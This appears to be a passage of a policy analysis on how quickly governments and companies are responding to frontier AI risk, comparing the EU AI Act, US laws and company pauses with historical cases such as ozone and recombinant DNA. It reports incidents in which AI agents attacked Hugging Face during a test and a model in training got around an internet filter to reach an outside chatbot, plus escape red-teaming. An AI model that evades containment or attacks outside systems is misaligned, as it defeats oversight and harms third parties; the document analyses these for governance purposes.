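Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to assess and reduce their "systemic risks". The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, about Anthropic's annualised revenue in September, 3% would be almost $2 billion.

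The Commission prefers to start by talking to companies about how they comply, and expected these talks to continue much as before. Its AI Office, which supervises the models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the summer's attacks by AI agents. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, what happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies have changed since.

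Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that companies report incidents but that the Commission still lacks a complete picture. It learned of some cases from the press, and she thinks the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). These gaps would make it hard for a regulator to justify withdrawing a model.

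The Commission seems not to have opened a formal investigation into the two companies by November, when Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are "also possible". Some reports overstate how far enforcement has gone. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating the companies.

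It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replies that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could punish an escape but would have little say over the testing that led to it. This gap is serious for loss-of-control risk because the first escape may matter most.

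The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell have since written to EU leaders. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

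The Act's outright bans concern other harms. It has prohibited social scoring and certain manipulative techniques since February 2025. On 2 December 2026 it also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, but not those for general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

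### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), and it also relies mainly on disclosure.

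The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says such commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. That standard could matter in a lawsuit after an accident, but the commitments don't oblige anyone to prevent one. An executive order Trump signed the same day mostly directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and places no duties on companies.

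The federal government then set up two new bodies. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that will consult groups including AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its cases against people who misuse AI. The task force's founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, also calls for advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force might deter some misuse, but it creates no new limits on what developers may build.

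Congress has produced AI bills but no laws. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of $20 million a day.

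This would limit the hazard much more directly than a disclosure law, but the bill has the same weakness as the EU Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not apply to a similar attack, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that one.

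Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The election may help the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports. Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump remains president, so any law needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

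The main binding federal limits apply to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that Chinese developers had used to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including one that investigators suspected of smuggling. These controls restrict who can train powerful models, but their purpose is to keep the United States ahead, and they don't limit how fast American companies develop AI.

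thezvi mentions a national policy for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. This small measure might reduce the danger from AI without regulating AI itself. If it obliges suppliers to refuse dangerous orders, someone with an AI system's instructions for a biological weapon would find it harder to make one.

### Agreements between countries

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gave November as the deadline for the next meeting. Before travelling to China that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described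 the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Bessent later announced that Trump and President Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Other countries therefore have no text to hold the two leaders to.

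The EU wants a global agreement on AI safety, and several of its ministers called for one on 1 December, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Canada has proposed an international "Technology Stability Board". Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A treaty limiting frontier AI is still a proposal, and it lacks the support of the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

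### What companies have promised

Leading AI companies have written policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities, and these can limit the hazard more directly than most of the laws do. When OpenAI judged in September that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking skills, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work after the summer's incidents.

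But a company can change its own policy when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, because a pause by one company might let a less careful rival overtake it. But competition was the main reason for having such a pledge, and the revised policy doesn't require a pause when competition is strongest.

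Voluntary restraint has failed before. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet edit the genes of human embryos and let them develop into babies, but in 2018 a researcher in China announced that he had done it. China made this a crime only afterwards, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026). Leading AI companies also stand to earn enormous sums by abandoning voluntary limits.

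| Measure | Binding? | What it does about the hazard | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for advanced models | Yes | Companies must reduce risks, but largely assess themselves | Requests for information |
| California and New York laws | Yes, New York from January 2027 | Mainly disclosure | Several states are investigating the incidents, according to Virkkunen |
| US chip export rules | Yes | Limit China's access to computing power | Licences and blacklists |
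| White House accord | No | Promises controls and audits | None possible in law |
| US–China dialogue | No | Talks and a channel for incidents | None |
| Company policies | No | Can restrict a model directly | By the company itself |

### Has effective action begun?

People who think effective action has begun can point to the EU Act, which requires companies to reduce risks as well as disclose them. It covers every advanced model sold in the EU, a market few companies would want to lose. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code of practice that sets out how to comply. A lack of penalties does not show that the Act has had no effect, because rules can change behaviour before anyone is fined.

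The summer's incidents are the first evidence that the response has not come far. The duty to reduce systemic risks had been in force for almost a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Commission could not yet enforce that duty, which partly excuses the failure, but nobody outside the companies can show that the hazard has fallen since August. Britain's asbestos rules of 1931 also show that passing a rule may achieve little.

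The case against counting the EU's rules as effective action is stronger. Effective action has to be binding and also reduce the hazard, and nobody has yet shown that the rules reduce it. That could change quickly, since the Commission already has the legal power it needs. If it ordered one company to fix a dangerous weakness before releasing a model, and the company complied, that would be a good argument for dating effective action to 2026 or 2027.

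### How far along was the ozone response?

The response to ozone depletion began with research and partial national limits. Countries then agreed to the 1985 Vienna Convention, a framework treaty without limits, and later to binding international limits, which they then tightened. AI has not followed this order exactly, because governments signed the Bletchley Declaration before most of them had any national AI rules. But that declaration and the US–China dialogue are both weaker than the Vienna Convention, because neither is a treaty.

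AI is therefore entering the second stage. The EU Act is much broader than the American ban on CFCs in spray cans, but the ban took a harmful product off the shelves, and the Act has not yet had a comparable effect on any advanced model. Still, it seems too harsh to put AI entirely in the research stage, because a regulator can now recall an AI model across most of Europe, and no regulator could have done that with CFCs in the mid-1970s.

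Whether this is slow depends on the warning date. By late 2026, about 3 years have passed if the warning came in 2023, and 12 if it came in 2014. The next table shows what earlier responses had achieved 3 and 12 years after their warnings.

| Case | 3 years after the warning | 12 years after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | US ban on CFCs in spray cans (1977) | Framework convention, binding limits a year away (1986) |
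| Acid rain | No international study yet (1971) | Convention without firm cuts, US research programme beginning (1980) |
| Leaded petrol | No US limits (1968) | US limits in force and lead levels falling (1977) |

Counting from 2023, the response to AI risk is slightly behind the response to ozone depletion and well ahead of the responses to leaded petrol and acid rain. Counting from 2014, it is far behind the responses to ozone depletion and leaded petrol and roughly level with the response to acid rain, which took another ten years to produce a US law.

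The response to ozone depletion took 19 years to get from the first partial limits to nearly complete control. The framework convention came eight years after the spray-can ban, the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later, and industrialised countries had to stop making CFCs nine years after that. If the EU used its powers to restrict a dangerous model in 2027 and the rest of the response to AI moved at the same speed, binding international limits would come in 2037 and nearly complete control in 2046. The limits would come ten years too late for an automated researcher in 2027 and five years too late for the Metaculus date of 2032. They would be in time for full automation in 2040, but nearly complete control would be in time only for the 2050 forecast.

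## Can a response be faster than in the past successes?

People have sometimes brought a dangerous technology under some control within a year or two, rather than the usual thirteen to thirty years. In most of these cases, much of the work was done before the crisis began, and the quick measures often dealt with only part of the danger. For AI, a lag of about eight years between warning and response is defensible. Counting from a 2023 warning, the response would come around 2031, in time for the 2032 forecast but too late for the 2027 one.

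### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use DNA from a virus that causes tumours in monkeys. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 argued until midnight over the possible hazards. Robert Pollack, a colleague, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff would be safe, so he postponed the experiment.

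On 26 July 1974, Berg and others published a letter asking scientists to stop two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria kinds of resistance they did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that the research should continue under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines in mid-1976, two years after the letter and five after the discussion in Sicily. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the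 laboratory.

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research, and the NIH paid for most of it, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Waiting delayed the scientists' research but lost them hardly any income, because the biotechnology industry barely existed. But Congress passed no law, and researchers with other funding did not have to follow the guidelines. The danger also turned out to be small. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, still called the risks hypothetical. The case is good evidence that scientists can take precautions quickly, but it can't show that the precautions prevented a disaster.

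In 2015, Katja Grace of AI Impacts studied Asilomar and a much earlier attempt to act on a risk. The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it in 1934, eleven years before anyone built an atomic bomb. He had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret. In 1939, after the discovery of fission, he asked other physicists to stop publishing their results, but a group in Paris published anyway. He then helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in the bomb because he feared Germany would build one first.

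Szilárd had far more lead time than Berg and achieved much less control. He needed the agreement of scientists in rival countries on the edge of war, whereas Berg mostly needed colleagues who depended on the same funder. People at Asilomar acted only as the technology arrived, so Asilomar is not a precedent for controlling a technology decades ahead.

### Laws after a disaster

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took in pregnancy, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned its maker in November 1961, and the company withdrew it from the German market within weeks. In October 1962, eleven months after Lenz's warning, the United States passed a law requiring drug companies to prove that a new medicine works before selling it.

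The United States acted this quickly partly because it already had a drug regulator and a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices, and his bill was struggling until newspapers reported how narrowly the country had escaped. The disaster alone doesn't explain the speed, because Britain had many more victims than the United States, where an official named Frances Kelsey had refused to approve the drug, yet Britain did not pass a comparable law until 1968.

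AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) includes other American laws that quickly followed a scandal or accident. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. In 1972 the public learned that researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and a law on research with human subjects followed in 1974.

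Both responses look slower if measured from an earlier warning or to full implementation. A Public Health Service employee objected to the Tuskegee study in 1966, eight years before the law. The oil law phased out single-hulled tankers so gradually that the last ones could use American waters until 2015. A shock can also make people angry at something that didn't cause it. AI Impacts links mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic engineering, to a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified crops.

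### Chernobyl and the Covid-19 vaccines

A nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, countries adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One obliges a country to warn others about an accident whose radiation might cross borders, and the other covers emergency help. The Soviet Union was already a member of the agency, and both sides of the Cold War trusted the agency's experts. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which the negotiators could build on.

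These conventions are the fastest treaties in this comparison, but they don't make a reactor any less likely to explode. The response to Chernobyl took eight years if we count only action that reduces the hazard, because countries didn't adopt a binding convention on the safety of the plants until 1994.

Covid-19 vaccines were quick even by that stricter standard. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine in December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines imitate. Governments also paid companies large sums to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

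The eleven months therefore followed many years of preparation. The vaccine took seventeen years if we count from the SARS outbreak of 2003, the first warning that a new coronavirus could spread around the world. It was also a technical remedy that most governments badly wanted, whereas limits on a profitable technology are harder to agree on. Even with vaccines, rich countries secured most of the early supply for themselves.

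### When do shocks lead to treaties?

*When Have Warning Shots Led to International Agreements?* (The Option Space newsletter, 2025) examines past warning shots, which it defines as any events that make an extreme future risk vivid to politicians and the public. The cases had to be well documented, clearly defined, often cited in debates about AI, and varied in how much cooperation followed. The table lists the cases that can be dated and counted.

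| Event | New binding treaty? | Time after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No | |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, on warnings and assistance | 5 months |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Yes, the Montreal Protocol | 2 years |
| SARS, 2003 | No, but countries revised existing health regulations | 2 years |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | No, only a voluntary action plan | |
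| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | No | |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Yes, the Pandemic Agreement | 5 years |

Three of the seven events led to a new binding treaty, and a fourth led to the revised health regulations, which are also binding. We can't use this share to estimate how often shocks produce treaties, because the cases were chosen partly to include both outcomes. The times are more useful. The three treaties took five months, two years and five years, and the slowest has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

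The Option Space finds that shocks are more likely to produce an agreement under five conditions: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, countries' interests are compatible and a solution is ready. Fukushima had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA already existed, but the harm was mostly in Japan and no treaty followed.

A failed shock can still be useful later. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl. If AI follows this pattern, the incidents of summer 2026 might matter mainly because of the institutions created in response.

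### Agreements drafted in advance

Governments could prepare an AI agreement now and adopt it after a crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, recommend this because they doubt that much cooperation on the most advanced AI is possible beforehand. The report sets out three requirements:

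- **A settled core.** Governments agree in advance on the main obligations, the wording and, broadly, how to enforce them.
- **Replaceable parts.** They can fit the text to the crisis, for example by choosing which companies or institutions it covers, and amend it later.
- **Existing means of enforcement.** They can use inspectors, regulators or courts that already work, instead of waiting to create new ones.

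The model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to the Montreal Protocol. According to Chatham House, the United States had led the drafting of an amendment years before enough countries were willing to agree. Having a text ready made the last stage faster, but it didn't make the other countries willing to agree.

Preparation probably helps most after a shock, because public attention soon moves on. In December 2021, while the Omicron variant was spreading, WHO members agreed to write a pandemic treaty. They finished in 2025, when the urgency had faded. If they had already had a draft with an agreed core, they might have finished while governments were still frightened.

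Draft agreements exist for AI, but they are not ready to use because governments have not yet agreed to them. In November 2025, for instance, researchers published the full text of a possible treaty against building superintelligence, but no government has adopted it. Governments would also need to know which events should trigger an agreement. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes criteria and tests them on ten incidents. Under these criteria, an AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its code would lead only to an alert, whereas a Russian-linked campaign to feed propaganda into AI training data would be escalated to the international level. A system focused on loss of control might well rank these two incidents in the opposite order.

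Practical capacity is further behind. One heading in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) reads "Response capacity exists on paper only".

### Does AI meet the conditions for speed?

The best reason to expect a fast response is that only a few companies can train the most capable models. These companies also depend on a very concentrated supply of chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. A government that controlled access to chips would have something like the power over these companies that the NIH had over biologists, who could not easily work without its money.

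But the biologists gave up a few experiments for a year or two, while AI companies would be giving up part of a very large business. CFC manufacturers faced a similar loss until DuPont developed profitable alternatives, after which it supported regulation. AI has no comparable alternative, because the general abilities that make a model dangerous are also what customers pay for. Some narrow limits might still cost companies little revenue. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra's full hacking capabilities from most users and could still sell access to its other capabilities.

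The 2026 incidents had a clear cause, since OpenAI and Anthropic admitted their part, but they did little visible damage. Even the far more disruptive WannaCry computer attack led to hardly any international rules. In May 2017 it locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel operations. Britain reorganised its own defences afterwards. Chatham House attributes the weak international response to the lack of an institution with the authority or the plans to act.

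A larger AI disaster might not help either. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a LessWrong post, argues that people may respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack by buying more AI for defence. After an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI was involved. The post leaves accidents in which an AI system acts by itself for future research. Its argument may be too pessimistic for those cases, because defence is a less convincing reason to build more of a system that has just attacked someone.

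Rivalry between states is the most serious obstacle to a worldwide agreement. Wilkinson and her co-authors wrote in March that the United States saw no reason to restrict its industry through treaties, and that China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to its models. The two countries have since begun a dialogue, but neither has publicly accepted inspections.

Arms control offers little hope of a quick solution. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 during a two-day research event. Almost 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

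In 2007, states that wanted to ban cluster munitions got around a deadlock in the usual UN forum by negotiating outside it. They set themselves a two-year deadline and allowed voting, so no single country could block the text. Eventually 111 states signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have little influence over most of the leading developers unless it included the countries that control the supply of chips.

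The other way is to agree only on what each side can check from a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued about nuclear tests since 1958, largely over inspections. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, they signed a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. A similar AI agreement might cover very large data centres, which are visible in satellite images, but those images don't show what a company is training inside.

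Together, the conditions favour quick rules by a few governments much more than a quick global treaty. None of the fast cases here produced a treaty between rivals that included on-site inspections.

### Could AI speed up the response?

AI may speed up the response as well as shorten the time available. An OpenAI paper on international security lists faster scientific discovery and better planning and coordination among the abilities that could change how states act. But the paper describes coordination in "complex strategic competition", so the same tools might help governments outmanoeuvre each other.

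How much faster research would help depends on how much of the delay is due to research. In the acid rain case, nine years passed before a study settled where the sulphur came from, and another thirteen before the US passed its law. If AI had made the research ten times as fast, the nine years would have become about one, and the total would have fallen from 22 years to about 14. The gain would have been smaller for leaded petrol, since engineers had known of a substitute from the 1920s and companies didn't want to use it. Similarly, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days, and most of the following months went on testing and manufacturing.

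AI safety research may be easier to speed up because much of it consists of programming and computer experiments. AI could also compare and translate treaty drafts and work out what each proposal would cost each country. This would save officials time, but most of the long delays in earlier negotiations came from governments that understood a proposal and opposed it.

Monitoring looks like the most natural use, since AI agents now produce far more text than people can read. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,300 very long transcripts, and METR and Redwood Research used AI agents to help analyse them. According to MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Some of the major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, and better agents could not have made up for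 the missing data.

For AI to help governments in time, useful tools would have to exist well before the dangerous systems do. Governments would also have to adopt the tools about as quickly as companies do, and be able to trust them, even though the best ones would probably come from the companies they supervise. If an automated researcher arrives in 2027, there is almost no time for this. If progress is gradual and full automation comes in 2040, governments could have a decade of increasingly good tools. AI help is therefore most plausible where the window is already long, and it would be unwise to subtract years from the lag because of it.

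### A defensible shorter lag

The fastest figures, from five months to two years, are too short for AI because they start from a shock and leave out the preparation. Counted from an earlier warning, or to a measure that reduced the hazard, responses took five years for recombinant DNA, eight for research on human subjects and eight for nuclear safety after Chernobyl. Similarly, the EU takes an average of seven years to phase out a chemical after identifying it as very dangerous. Eight years is at the slow end of these figures, which seems right given the money and rivalry involved in AI. It is still optimistic, because people moved quickly in these cases.

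This eight-year lag applies to binding limits set by the few governments with power over the leading companies or their chips. It can't be counted from 2008 or 2014, because no effective action had been taken by 2016 or 2022. The next table counts the faster lags from the later warning dates.

| Lag | Warning | Effective action by | In time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, as after the ozone hole | 2026 | 2028 | 2032, 2040 and 2050 |
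| 5 years, as for recombinant DNA | 2023 | 2028 | 2032, 2040 and 2050 |
| 8 years | 2023 | 2031 | 2032, 2040 and 2050 |
| 8 years | 2026 | 2034 | 2040 and 2050 |

With equal weight on 2027, 2040 and 2050, an eight-year lag raises the chance of a response in time from 35% to 67% for a 2023 warning. The whole gain comes from the two later dates. Under the 2032 forecast, the response would take effect in 2031, only a year ahead. For loss of control, the deadline for that forecast moves to 2029, so the same response would be two years late. Only the two rows that end in 2028 would meet the 2029 deadline, and both would require effective limits within about two years.

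Even the shortest lag in the table would run past 2027. By then, governments could realistically rely only on powers they already have, such as the European Commission's power to restrict a model, and on whatever the companies agree to do.

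## Can the arrival of transformative AI be delayed, and is delay worth it under every forecast?

AI companies can delay transformative AI by developing models more slowly, so lead time depends partly on what they and their governments decide. The pauses they have announced so far last from eleven days to about six weeks, so none would add even a year of lead time. A longer delay is probably worthwhile if an automated researcher would otherwise arrive in 2027. If one is ten or more years away, it makes more sense to prepare now and slow down later.

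### What each proposal would slow

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing", or deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development without necessarily stopping it. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign without agreeing on how near the danger is. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

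In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits, and their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He warned that some coordination between companies is legally difficult, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law.

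On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal limits on using AI to build its own successors, though he still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Companies would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for such work, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

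Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, argues in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Such a pause would directly interrupt the feedback loop, because an automated researcher would mainly produce better algorithms.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would ideally like the whole industry to pause and governments to then negotiate an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

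### The pauses so far

| Company | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Training of its latest model | Just over two weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported in September that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the run restarted on 28 August.

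The eleven-day September pause gave OpenAI enough time to repair a known fault, but making AI reliably pursue the right goals is a research problem, and no one knows when it will be solved. A model in training was trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog post when it got around a weak internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the run. An automatic shutdown that staff expected had not happened. OpenAI added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the connection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of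 their test environments, and fixed the flaws they found before training resumed on 1 October.

Anthropic's delay is different because the company says no incident caused it. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, so the next model may arrive less than six weeks late. However, Anthropic says it will extend the delay in January if it is not satisfied with its progress.

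The three pauses total about ten weeks, and OpenAI's two account for less than four of them. Neither company's pause stopped the other, so the ten weeks should not be counted as a delay to the whole field.

### How much delay would be enough?

The table shows the effect of a two-year delay, Amodei's upper figure, after a 2023 warning. It assumes the usual lags of 13 to 30 years, all equally likely.

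| Forecast | Window now | Window with two years' delay | Chance of a response in time | Delay needed for a 13-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 years | 6 years | 0%, unchanged | 9 years |
| 2032 | 9 years | 11 years | 0%, unchanged | 4 years |
| 2040 | 17 years | 19 years | Rises from 24% to 35% | None |
| 2050 | 27 years | 29 years | Rises from 82% to 94% | None |

If AI would otherwise arrive in 2027, a two-year delay is much too short for a response at the historical pace. The ozone response took thirteen years, and allowing even that much time from 2023 would require a nine-year delay, until 2036. If the count starts from a warning in 2014 instead, a two-year delay helps a little, because it lengthens the time available from 13 to 15 years and raises the chance of responding in time from 0 to 12%.

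A faster response makes a short delay more valuable. If the response to the 2023 warning took eight years, it would come two years too late to prevent loss of control under the Metaculus forecast of 2032, so delaying transformative AI by two years would be just enough. If an automated researcher were otherwise due in 2027, the delay would have to be four years.

Slowing down is also less effective than stopping. Suppose an automated researcher is one year away at the present pace. Halving the pace would delay it by one year. A two-year delay would require cutting the pace to a third, and a nine-year delay would require cutting it to a tenth. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, and undoing that entire doubling would delay a 2027 arrival by only about a year.

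The effect of the proposed waiting period, by contrast, grows as research gets faster. These invented cases show the time between successive generations of models.

| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 4% longer | 25% longer |
| 120 days | 12% longer | 75% longer |
| 30 days | 47% longer | 4 times as long |

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. That would hardly matter while people still do most of the research, but a 90-day wait would severely limit a company whose AI could build a successor in a month. The actual effects would be smaller than this suggests, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

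A delay does not shorten the response, so it helps only if people use the time. The proposed uses are mostly technical work that companies could begin at once. Two years may be enough to protect models from theft, even if a treaty would take much longer. A short delay can therefore achieve more than the historical lags suggest, but only against dangers that companies can reduce without new laws.

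### Rivals

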